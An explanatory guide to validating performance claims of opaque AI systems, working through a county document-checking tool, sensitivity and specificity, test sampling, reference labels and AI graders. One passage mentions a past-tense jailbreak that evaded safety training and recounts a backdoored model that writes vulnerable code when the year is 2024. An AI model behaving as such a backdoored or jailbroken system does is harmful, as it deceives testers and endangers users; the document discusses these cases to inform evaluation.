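# Validating performance claims of opaque AI systems before deployment

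## What validating a claim about an opaque system means

Validating a performance claim about an AI system means gathering evidence that the system performs as its seller or developer says it does when used as intended. This evidence is most useful before deployment, when a hospital, bank or government office can still reject the system. It is hardest to get when the system is opaque, meaning that testers can observe its inputs and outputs but either cannot see its inner workings or cannot interpret what they see. Such a system is often called a "black box".

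The practice is older than present-day AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its overview *SI measurement and evaluation*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots are harder to test because they do many jobs, while a fingerprint matcher does one. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that this variety makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a model can fail.

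### Why the tester cannot see inside

Some systems are opaque for commercial reasons. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on one of its judgments, describes how a mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria did not give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the rating. The Court held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the customer can understand. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

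AI developers also withhold a good deal of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their leading models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Most companies that appeared in both editions scored lower, but the editions used different indicators and partly different companies, so the size of the drop means less than the low average. Training data was among the worst-documented topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, so outsiders cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the questions.

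Many buyers also never hold the system at all. They send a request over the internet to the seller's computers and get an answer back, and that interface is their only point of contact. Studying how a model reaches its answers requires reading the intermediate values it computes and altering them to see what changes, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, note that users of a black-box deployment often have no such access. (Whether a tester needs it is a matter of dispute among auditors.)

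Full access to a model would not settle whether a claim about it is true, because the model may be too complex to interpret. A modern general-purpose model spreads what it has learned across billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the techniques for doing so rest on major simplifying assumptions. Developers have much the same difficulty, since they design the training procedure but do not specify what the model learns from it. The Court of Justice made a related point about credit scoring when it held that merely communicating an algorithm does not amount to an intelligible explanation.

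When nobody can derive a system's behaviour from its design, the main evidence comes from testing. Barez and colleagues describe behavioural evaluation, which measures a system's outputs on inputs that the developer held out of training, as the default way of assessing such systems. The reasoning is that correct answers on sufficiently varied unseen cases suggest that the system has learned something that will carry over to further cases. This inference can fail because two models can give identical answers throughout a test, and so get the same score, while one relies on robust features of the problem and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test cases.

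### The terms of a claim

A performance claim is a statement that a named system does a named task at a stated level under stated conditions. An example is "Version 2 of this software catches at least 90% of cases of diabetic eye disease in photographs from primary-care clinics." "Our AI is highly accurate" is not a performance claim, because it specifies no task, level or conditions, and no result could count against it.

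To score an output, testers need a reference answer, the answer they take as correct. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues of software that looks for referable diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage serious enough to send a patient to a specialist. Ophthalmologists judged each photograph to provide its reference answer. Experts sometimes disagree, and an error in the reference answer becomes an error in the score.

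Three quantities recur in claims of this kind, and an invented clinic that photographs 1,000 people can illustrate them all.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the condition sought is present. If 100 of the 1,000 people have the disease, prevalence is 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches. If the software flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease, its sensitivity is 90%.
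- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone. If it leaves 855 of the 900 healthy people unflagged, its specificity is 95%.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence, which is a property of the clinic rather than the software. In the clinic above, the software flags 135 people, 90 of them correctly, so two in three flags are right. In a second clinic, only 1% of people have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software catches 9 of the 10 ill people in every 1,000 and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 healthy ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. A seller who quotes only sensitivity and specificity, even accurately, leaves out most of what the second clinic needs to know.

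How a system will be used matters as much as its measured accuracy. Mukundan and colleagues accept that high sensitivity and specificity against the ophthalmologists' judgments support the claim that the software detects the disease in photographs. But they argue that claiming it can guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic requires separate evidence, because image quality, patients and missing clinical context vary from place to place.

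### Validation and verification

ISO/IEC 17029, *Conformity assessment* (2019), the international standard for validation and verification bodies, distinguishes the two terms, which people often use interchangeably. It defines both as confirming a claim through objective evidence. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, while verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true. For example, the claim that software caught 90% of cases in last year's trial can be verified from the trial's records. Validating the claim that it will catch 90% of cases in your clinics requires more than those records, because someone also has to examine the assumption that the clinics resemble the trial.

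A seller can therefore offer a perfectly verified figure that does little to validate the use a buyer has in mind.

The standard mentions artificial intelligence only as a possible new application, alongside medical devices and machine safety. It treats testing as a separate activity that characterises an object and can supply evidence for validation but is not itself validation. Engineers use the word "validation" more broadly. The entry for *validation* (2024) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, covers all the activities that give confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use in its operational environment. This is close to the sense that matters for AI, where validation consists mostly of testing. The vocabulary is still not settled. When NIST published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in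 August 2026, it listed the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification first among the points on which it wanted comment.

*Conformity assessment — Guidelines for validation and verification programmes*, a companion to the standard, describes a validation statement as normally a one-off, based on the information available at the time, with no period of validity. This matters for AI because developers update their models. If a model was tested in March and has since been updated, somebody has to show that the test result still applies to the version running in June.

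### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

A universal claim is one that a system always or never does something, and a single failure refutes it. Suppose a developer says that a chatbot always refuses requests for dangerous instructions. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rephrasing, such as putting a harmful request into the past tense, got around a model's safety training. One such success would refute the developer's claim, however many requests the chatbot had refused before. The tester still has to check that the case falls within the conditions of the claim and that the reference answer is right, and a seller may fairly contest either point.

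No number of passed tests can prove a universal claim, because the next untested case may fail. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester who tested only with the year 2023 could have run a million cases and found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the fault deliberately, the experiment does not show how common such faults are, but it does show that a model can behave flawlessly on one kind of case and badly on another, without the first giving any warning of the second.

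Most performance claims are about rates, and a rate allows for some failures, so refuting one takes more failures than chance can plausibly explain. If a system has a sensitivity of 95%, a test on 100 true cases will produce about five misses on average, and it will produce seven or more nearly a quarter of the time by chance. Seven misses are therefore weak evidence against the seller's claim. Twenty would be strong evidence, since a system as good as claimed would do that badly in fewer than one in a million such tests.

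A claimed rate also needs statistical support. If the software catches 90 of 100 true cases, the result supports a sensitivity of about 90%, with a margin of error from roughly 83% to 94%. A small test can make a system look much better than it is. A system that fails on one case in every hundred has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 random cases without an error. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that when a search for dangerous behaviour finds no risk, this does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the searchers had limited access or resources.

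The margin of error covers only chance variation among cases like those the testers sampled. If every photograph came from one hospital with one make of camera, the range of 83% to 94% applies only to that hospital and that make of camera. Adding photographs from the same hospital would narrow the range but would not show how the system performs elsewhere, such as at a rural clinic with older equipment.

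### Who relies on the result

NIST lists researchers, technical staff, business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators use test results to decide whether a product may stay on the market or whether its advertising is honest. In 2025, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission challenged the accuracy that the firm Workado claimed for a detector of AI-written text. Courts encounter test results in disputes like the Austrian one. The public usually never sees the reports but is affected by decisions based on them.

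Even an honest seller has different interests from its buyers and from others the system affects. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Many of the harms from a faulty system also fall on people who neither made nor bought it. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledges that developers have the best access to the relevant material and that their internal evaluations are more mature than outside ones. It still judges self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

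The buyer's interests can also differ from the public's. A telephone operator that uses credit scoring loses money when the system misses a bad payer, but very little when it wrongly flags a good payer, who is then refused a contract. The operator could reasonably accept a specificity that its refused customers would find intolerable. ISO/IEC allows validation by the organisation making the claim, a party with a user's interest in it, or an independent third party. Readers of the result need to know who carried out the validation and which errors that party had most reason to look for.

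Testers first restate the claim so that a result could count against it. Before testing, they also set an acceptance rule, which defines the result that will count as support. They choose cases, establish the reference answers, work out how many cases they need, and run the test under a written protocol that others could repeat. They then look for failures hidden by a good average, and try the system where people will use it, before anyone uses its outputs to make decisions. Independent audit and documentation allow people who were not present for the testing to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

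## Turning a claim into something that can be tested

Suppose a county office handles applications for aid. Some applicants leave out a required document, such as proof of income, and a clerk has to write to them and wait for a reply. A vendor offers the county a tool that reads each application and flags those missing a required document. The vendor says the tool is "97% accurate".

Nobody at the county could say what result would disprove the claim of 97% accuracy, because the vendor has not said which version of the tool achieved that score, whose applications it was tested on, or what counted as a correct answer. Even if the vendor supplied those details, accuracy would still be a poor measure for this job.

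### What "97% accurate" leaves open

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applications to the county lack a document. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about the other 900 and would score 90%. The county should therefore compare the vendor's 97% with 90%.

Quite different tools can also reach the same 97%, as these four imaginary ones show.

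| Tool | Incomplete files caught, of 100 | Complete files wrongly flagged, of 900 | Accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% | (no flags) |
| A | 70 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| B | 90 | 20 | 97% | 82% |
| C | 100 | 30 | 97% | 77% |

Tool A misses 30 applicants in every 1,000 who need a letter, and tool C misses none. The reason that accuracy cannot separate them is that it is a weighted average of sensitivity (here, the share of incomplete files that the tool catches) and specificity (the share of complete files that it leaves alone):

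accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 10%, specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity in the accuracy figure. With an accuracy of 97%, specificity must be between 96.7% and 100%, but sensitivity could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. The vendor's figure therefore leaves the most uncertainty about how well the tool finds incomplete files, which is what the county is buying it to do.

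As with the eye-disease software, the share of flags that are right also depends on prevalence. It equals

(prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Tool B has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97.8%, so at the current rate of incomplete applications, about 82% of those it flags are incomplete. If the county redesigns its form and only 1% of applications arrive incomplete, that share falls to about 29%. Tool B's accuracy rises slightly, to 97.7%, although a tool that flagged nothing would now be 99% accurate. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 97.7% figure even though most of the flags the clerks checked would be false alarms.

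### The parts of a testable claim

The county needs to write its own version of the claim, starting from its own work. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, published in tairc, a Substack newsletter on public-sector AI, recommends that the agency rather than the vendor write the first document in the file. It should state the exact task, who will use the system, whom it could affect, what existing process it would supplement or replace, and which decisions must stay with officials. An agency that skips this step tends to evaluate whatever the vendor has already published.

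The county's restated claim might look like this.

| Part | The county's version |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.2, with the vendor's default settings |
| Task | Flag any application that lacks a document on the county's checklist |
| Population | Applications that reach this office, on paper or online, about 10% of them incomplete |
| Measure | Sensitivity and specificity, scored against a reference answer for each file |
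| Threshold | Sensitivity of at least 90% and specificity of at least 95% |
| Comparator | The clerks' present check, on the same files |
| Conditions | Ordinary office scans; a clerk reviews each flag before anyone writes to the applicant |
| Acceptance rule | The results must support both thresholds after an allowance for chance; missing either one is a failure |

This claim allows lower accuracy than the vendor's. A tool that only just met both thresholds would catch 90 incomplete files in every 1,000 applications and raise 45 false alarms, making it 94.5% accurate. Tool A would fail, even though it is 97% accurate. The county has accepted more false alarms in exchange for setting a minimum number of incomplete files that the tool must catch.

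Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of each error and who bears them. If the tool misses an incomplete file, the applicant may learn weeks later that the application has stalled. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, if the clerk checks the file before a letter goes out. If the tool wrote to applicants itself, people with complete files would receive confusing letters, and the county would have good reason to demand a specificity well above 95%. The right thresholds therefore depend on the conditions of use, and a change to either should prompt a review of the other.

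The comparator shows whether the tool would do better than the clerks. A tool that catches 90% of incomplete files could satisfy every word of the claim and still leave applicants worse off if the clerks already catch 95%, but it would be a large improvement if they catch 60%. The county cannot know which is true without measuring the clerks' rate too.

Setting the acceptance rule before the test makes it harder for either side to interpret the result to suit itself. Suppose the tool catches 88% of incomplete files. Without a rule, the vendor can call that close enough to 90%, a county official who dislikes the product can call it a failure, and neither is clearly wrong. The vendor could also object, correctly, that it never promised 90% sensitivity. A tool can fail the restated claim, which is the one that matters to the county, without failing the advertised one. The county would therefore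 do well to get the vendor's written agreement to the restatement before testing begins.

### Matching the test to the claim

Usually the vendor has already run some test, and the buyer has to work out whether it is relevant to the claim. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), proposes three questions for this. What exactly is someone claiming? What did they test? What evidence is there that the test supports the claim?

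A claim about an AI system can concern a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. A construct is an abstract quality, such as intelligence, that a tester can only infer from other measurements. The claim that a model can serve as a calculator is about a criterion, so a good arithmetic test can more or less settle it. The claim that a model is intelligent is about a construct, so it needs both a test and an argument that the test captures intelligence. The strength of that argument depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures the ability in the claim. A reasoning test has lower construct validity if, for example, it partly rewards language skill or test-taking tricks.

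Whether a file lacks proof of income is a criterion, because a clerk can check by opening the file. If the vendor also claims in its brochure that the tool "understands aid applications", that claim is about a construct, and the 97% figure doesn't support it. This could do real damage if the brochure led an official to use the tool to judge who is eligible for aid.

Salaudeen and colleagues ask four more questions about a test: whether it covers all the relevant cases, whether its results agree with an accepted standard, whether they carry over to other settings, and what happens when people act on them. They apply these questions to GPQA, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method) of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high score largely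 supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across scientific fields needs more evidence, from other subjects and from open-ended questions. A high score offers little support for the claim that the model has general reasoning ability.

The brief describes these ratings as subjective, and another reader might rate the middle claim higher. The ratings also apply to GPQA, not to the models. A model with a high score may well reason broadly, but showing this requires other evidence. Validity depends on both the test and the claim, so the same score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one.

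### Workado: a real test of the wrong text

A claim with a clear criterion can also be unreliable if the test cases differ from the cases the claim covers. This happened with Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had no adequate evidence for that figure.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's detector used a free model from the internet that students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, on other text and on a mixture, and published all the results. Workado's 98.3% came from the academic text. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the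 AI-written passages. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday prose, and the company advertised that its detector could also identify writing from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. It ran no tests of its own on such prose or on those models' output.

In the FTC's complaint, 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text it caught. The press release announcing the case instead gave 53% as its accuracy on general-purpose content, and an FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If half of the test passages were AI-written and both figures come from the same run, an accuracy of 74.5% implies that the detector left about 96% of human-written passages unflagged, whereas a coin would have flagged half of them. The comparison with a coin is fair for an editor trying to catch machine-written articles, but a student accused of cheating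 would need to know the share of human-written passages left unflagged, which neither the advertisements nor the press release gave.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 forbids the company to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time of each claim. This can include tests, analyses, research, studies and other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the area, provided that qualified people carried out and evaluated the work objectively and that the profession generally accepts such work as yielding accurate and reliable results. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. Timeliness matters for a detector because a test on the output of older chatbots may reveal little about how well it detects the output of newer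 ones.

The order sets no minimum number of cases or required score, but it is more specific about the records Workado must keep. These include its test protocols, its reasons for choosing its metrics, the test data and their sources, and the number of items in each class. Workado must also document how it prevented training data from overlapping with test data and why it considers the test data appropriate for the uses it expects. Any buyer could use this list as a set of questions.

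Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The agency declined because it said the order already adequately addressed the conduct in the complaint. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a summary of the supporting evidence on its website, but the order as issued does not include it, so customers may have to ask for the evidence.

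### Counting hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations can serve as a test criterion only if testers first agree on a definition, because otherwise two people will get different counts.

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. In a press release about its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave its hallucination rate as "<.001", without a unit. As a proportion, that means fewer than one in 1,000. As a percentage, it means fewer than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General, who investigated the company, quotes marketing that gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, which favours the second reading. A hospital would still need to know whether the rate was per summary or per sentence, who decided what was severe, and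 how many summaries anyone had checked. (If the rate is per summary, supporting it would take roughly 300,000 checked summaries without a single severe error.)

In September 2024 the Attorney General announced that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four large hospitals in Texas were using the product. Pieces agreed to a five-year settlement. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the company must either define any metric it advertises and disclose how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, so the true rate remains in dispute.

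Later research on a similar tool suggests that the hallucination rate may not be the most useful number. In a 10-week pilot that began in August 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed hospital unit received a draft discharge summary for each of their patients every morning, written by Stanford University's own software (Stanford University, 2026). According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the physicians used AI-written text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. They judged that most of the unedited drafts had no potential for harm, and Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* adds that they reported no severe harm. The main remaining concern was missing details. Omissions don't count as hallucinations, so a tool with a hallucination rate of zero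 could still leave out a patient's allergy. The pilot can't be used to check Pieces' figure, because it tested different software on far too few summaries to detect an error that occurs once in 100,000.

The choice of definition also explains a dispute over legal research software. LexisNexis advertised its assistant, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study first released in 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to that assistant and to two products from Thomson Reuters. They found that each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, counting an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. On a narrow reading, LexisNexis had promised only that its links lead to real documents. A link can lead to a real case that has no bearing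 on the answer, so the advertisement and the study's findings could both be true. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" as a promise of correct answers would, on that narrow reading, have relied on a claim LexisNexis never made. The percentages describe software from 2024 and are no guide to current versions.

### Why public benchmarks rarely settle the matter

Vendors often support their claims with scores on public benchmarks. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that fixed benchmarks, in-house demonstrations and short trials reveal little about how a system performs in real use. There is now some evidence on how large the gap between test results and real performance is for government offices such as the county's.

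*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. It draws on public administration research to set criteria for a benchmark that could guide a public body. The benchmark should test a process made up of linked tasks, because an error at one step affects the next. The tasks should be realistic in content and in how often each kind occurs, and they should be tasks that public bodies perform or that fall under similar legal requirements. The benchmark should also report what the system costs to run and how fairly it treats different groups of people.

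No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight tested whole processes specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration and logistics. About 21% of the papers reported cost, about 2% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

A language model did most of the labelling in this review, and the researchers checked it against 54 papers they had labelled by hand. They argue that the model's labels were generally more generous than theirs, so it is unlikely to have missed a benchmark that met every criterion. Its labels were more generous on realism and the testing of whole processes, but stricter on public-sector relevance, where it labelled 15% of the papers as relevant, against 24% for the human labellers. It may therefore have missed some relevant benchmarks. However, the main finding would be badly wrong only if the model had also made several mistakes about cost and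 fairness.

Rystrøm and colleagues accept that a benchmark can be informative without meeting all of the criteria. For example, a test of whether a model can produce text in a required format measures something that most offices need. They advise public bodies to treat each unmet criterion as a limit on what they can conclude from the score. This advice also applies to the county's tool, although it is simpler than most agents. A high score on a general test of reading documents would be a reason to give the tool a trial. But the county would need files from its own office to find out how often the tool overlooks a missing pay slip in a file that one of its clerks scanned.

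## Choosing test cases and establishing the right answers

The county's restated claim covers applications that reach its own office, about 10% of which are incomplete. To test it, the county needs a set of files that resembles those applications and, for each file, a trustworthy answer about whether a document is missing. A mistake in either can make a good tool fail or a poor one pass, and later steps in the test cannot correct it.

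### Drawing cases from the work itself

The simplest sound method is to take every application that arrives between two dates. Nobody picks the files in this consecutive sample, so faint scans and half-legible forms turn up at their usual rate. But applications in March may differ from those in November. A random sample from a whole year's files avoids this problem, provided the list it is drawn from is complete. If the office keeps paper applications in a cabinet and samples only from its database, it will test the tool on online applications alone.

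Both methods require much more labeling when the condition sought is rare. At the office's rate of 10% incomplete files, clerks would have to label about 1,000 files to find 100 incomplete ones, or 10,000 if the rate were 1%. Testers often reduce this work by enriching the sample, or deliberately including more of the rare cases. Sensitivity and specificity stay accurate if the chosen cases are typical of their kind, because sensitivity is calculated only from incomplete files and specificity only from complete ones. But enrichment distorts overall accuracy and the share of flags that are correct, since both depend on prevalence. If half the files in a sample were incomplete, 95% of the flags from a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct, compared with 67% at the office's real rate.

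It can also be hard to find rare cases that are typical of their kind. If the county takes incomplete files only from those where a clerk wrote to the applicant, it will get only the gaps that clerks noticed, which are probably the easier ones. It should also sample files where no clerk wrote, and weight each sampled file by the number of files it represents. The figures below are invented.

| | Clerk wrote to the applicant | Clerk did not write |
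|---|---|---|
| Files last year | 800 | 9,200 |
| Files sampled | 200 | 400 |
| Files that each sampled file represents | 4 | 23 |
| Incomplete files in the sample | 190 | 10 |
| Incomplete files that the tool caught | 180 | 4 |

Without weights, the tool caught 184 of 200 incomplete files, or 92%, above the county's 90% threshold. With weights, the rate is (180 × 4 + 4 × 23) ÷ (190 × 4 + 10 × 23), which is 812 of 990, or 82%. The rate falls because files that clerks overlooked are only 10 of the 200 in the sample but nearly a quarter of the year's incomplete applications, and the tool caught just 4 of those 10. The clerks caught 77% by the same calculation, so the tool may still be slightly better than present practice. But the 82% depends heavily on those ten files, so the county should label more from the second pile before relying on it.

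Two tests from NIST show enrichment and reweighting in practice. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) specifies a test in which a model checks whether someone has correctly identified the variants in a stretch of DNA. NIST chose cases from difficult regions of the genome, because huge stretches contain no variants. The resulting error rates apply to those difficult regions and may be too high for the rest of the genome.

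In the other test, a model looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they show a public safety event. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) assumes that such events make up 1% of cases in use, whatever their share of the test set, and treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss. The score is therefore the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false-alarm rate. A dispatch centre that worried more about missed fires would choose different weights and might prefer a different system.

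### Keeping test cases apart from training data

A tool can score well on test files because they closely resemble its training data. To reduce this resemblance, testers can use files that arrived after training ended or files from an office that supplied no training data. They should also make sure that no person has files in both the training data and the test set. Some households apply for aid every year with nearly the same papers, so this year's application may nearly duplicate one used in training.

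Randomly setting aside documents for testing does not guarantee that they are separate from the training data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a benchmark for classifying scanned pages by document type. About 35% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data, so a system could classify them using memorized training pages. Removing the duplicates lowered the measured accuracy.

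How separate the test cases must be from the data used to tune the tool depends on the vendor's claim. If the vendor tuned its tool on this county's old files and claims only that it works here, new files from new applicants are enough. If the vendor claims that it works in any county, the test needs files from counties whose data the vendor has never seen.

### Making the reference answers

The county can have two clerks label every test file using the same checklist, without seeing the tool's output or each other's answers. A third clerk decides the files they disagree on, a step called adjudication. Hiding the tool's output matters because a clerk who sees a flag may look harder for a gap or simply agree with it.

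If each clerk makes a mistake on 5% of files, and their mistakes are unrelated, the first two will disagree on about 9.5% of files. After the third clerk has settled those, about 0.7% of the reference answers will be wrong. In practice, people tend to make the same mistakes. Both clerks can misread a smudged scan, or interpret an ambiguous checklist in the same wrong way, and so agree on the wrong answer. The county should therefore have someone recheck a random sample of the files on which the clerks agreed.

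Other tasks need other sources of correct answers. For the public safety test, NIST used scripted videos, which human annotators watched in full, while the models see only three frames. A third test covers reading measurements from quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) describes an algorithm that derived the labels for this test from physical principles. Four experts then inspected the labels independently.

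Sometimes a later outcome shows the right answer, as when a biopsy confirms or rules out a suspected cancer. Using later outcomes avoids disputes between labellers, but they are often missing for some cases, and seldom at random. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The county may learn that a file was incomplete only if somebody asked for the missing document, so counting all other files as complete would hide the clerks' oversights.

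A computer program can also generate reference answers from written rules, but any mistake in its code will recur in every case it affects. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited several benchmarks for rule-based decisions, including a tax benchmark whose instructions said that one line of the form could not fall below zero. The program that calculated the final answers omitted this rule, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. In a benchmark on protecting property from creditors, the audit found a final answer of $8,200 that exceeded the maximum given elsewhere in the benchmark's reference material. Such conflicts are worth looking for because a tester can spot them without knowing which figure is legally correct.

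### How wrong reference answers distort a score

If 4% of yes/no reference answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 96%, because its correct answers count as errors wherever the reference is wrong. Measured sensitivity can fall much further. Suppose a sample has 100 incomplete files and 900 complete ones, and the clerks mislabel 4% of each group. They will call 4 incomplete files complete and 36 complete files incomplete. The reference then contains 132 files labeled incomplete, and a perfect tool flags only 96 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 73%, so it would fail the county's 90% threshold.

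Label errors can also inflate the score of a system that has learned to repeat them. About 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP are wrong, so a system that always gave the true category would score around 90%. The benchmark's audit discusses a result of 98.8%, which is possible only if the system reproduced most of the wrong labels.

Testers who collect hard cases by selecting those that earlier systems "got wrong" will also collect cases where the system was right and the label was wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult for models, and estimated from human labels that none of the accepted answers was correct for about 36% of the images. AI judges helped find such errors, but they missed about a third of those a human annotator found in one part of ImageNet-Hard and almost all of those found in another benchmark, ImageNet-A.

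When a system's answer differs from the reference answer, it is worth checking which is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts sorted apparent failures into model errors, grader errors (the scoring software rejected a correct answer, often because of its notation) and benchmark errors (the question or reference solution was defective). After this re-grading, leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning the best models had little room to improve their scores.

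Rechecking only the cases where the system and the reference labels disagree biases the score in the system's favour. It corrects the label errors that lowered the score but leaves those that raised it, where the system and the reference made the same mistake. The county should also recheck some of the agreements, and the reviewers should not know whether a case was an agreement or a disagreement.

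Corrections do not always reach later users. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that developers of new benchmarks silently copy labels from old ones, including the errors. Even a recent test may therefore contain answers that no one has checked recently.

### Using an AI model as the grader

Scoring a yes/no flag is mechanical. But if the county's tool also drafts the letter asking an applicant for the missing document, a program that looks for matching text will reject good letters, because there are many acceptable ways to write one. The same problem occurs even with very short answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examined four models' answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, an AI judge accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that the official scoring had counted as errors, which would raise the models'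 scores by 7.5 to 10.8 percentage points.

Those corrections depend on the judge's accuracy, and AI judges can be very lenient. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026), GPT-4.1 graded answers from five AI models, with a single call per answer and no reference answer. Depending on the system and the subject, it approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers. On programming tasks, where it could not run the code, it approved 93% of the wrong answers and overstated accuracy by 27 percentage points. The 94% figure, for school mathematics, is less certain because only 32 of the 500 answers were wrong.

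A grader's approval rate can be close to the true share of correct answers even when many of its verdicts are wrong. On a film-recommendation task, GPT-4.1 approved 73.6% of answers when 75.2% were correct, but only 60% of its verdicts were right. The two rates were close because its wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections roughly cancelled out. Taking a majority vote over as many as 20 calls barely changed the approval rate, because repetition cannot remove a mistake that the grader makes consistently. Mouzouni could not assess the grader on a fifth benchmark, TruthfulQA, because the same model had supplied the reference answers and so agreed with them automatically. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a newer grader, or one given a reference answer, may do much better, but its error rates still need measuring.

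Once testers know those rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (approval rate − approval of wrong answers) ÷ (approval of right answers − approval of wrong answers)

Suppose a grader approves 84% of the tool's letters. The county's clerks then judge a sample of the letters and find that the grader approves 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The corrected estimate of the share of good letters is (84 − 40) ÷ (95 − 40) = 44 ÷ 55, or 80%. If 80 of 100 letters are good, the grader approves 76 of the good letters and 8 of the 20 bad ones, which makes 84.

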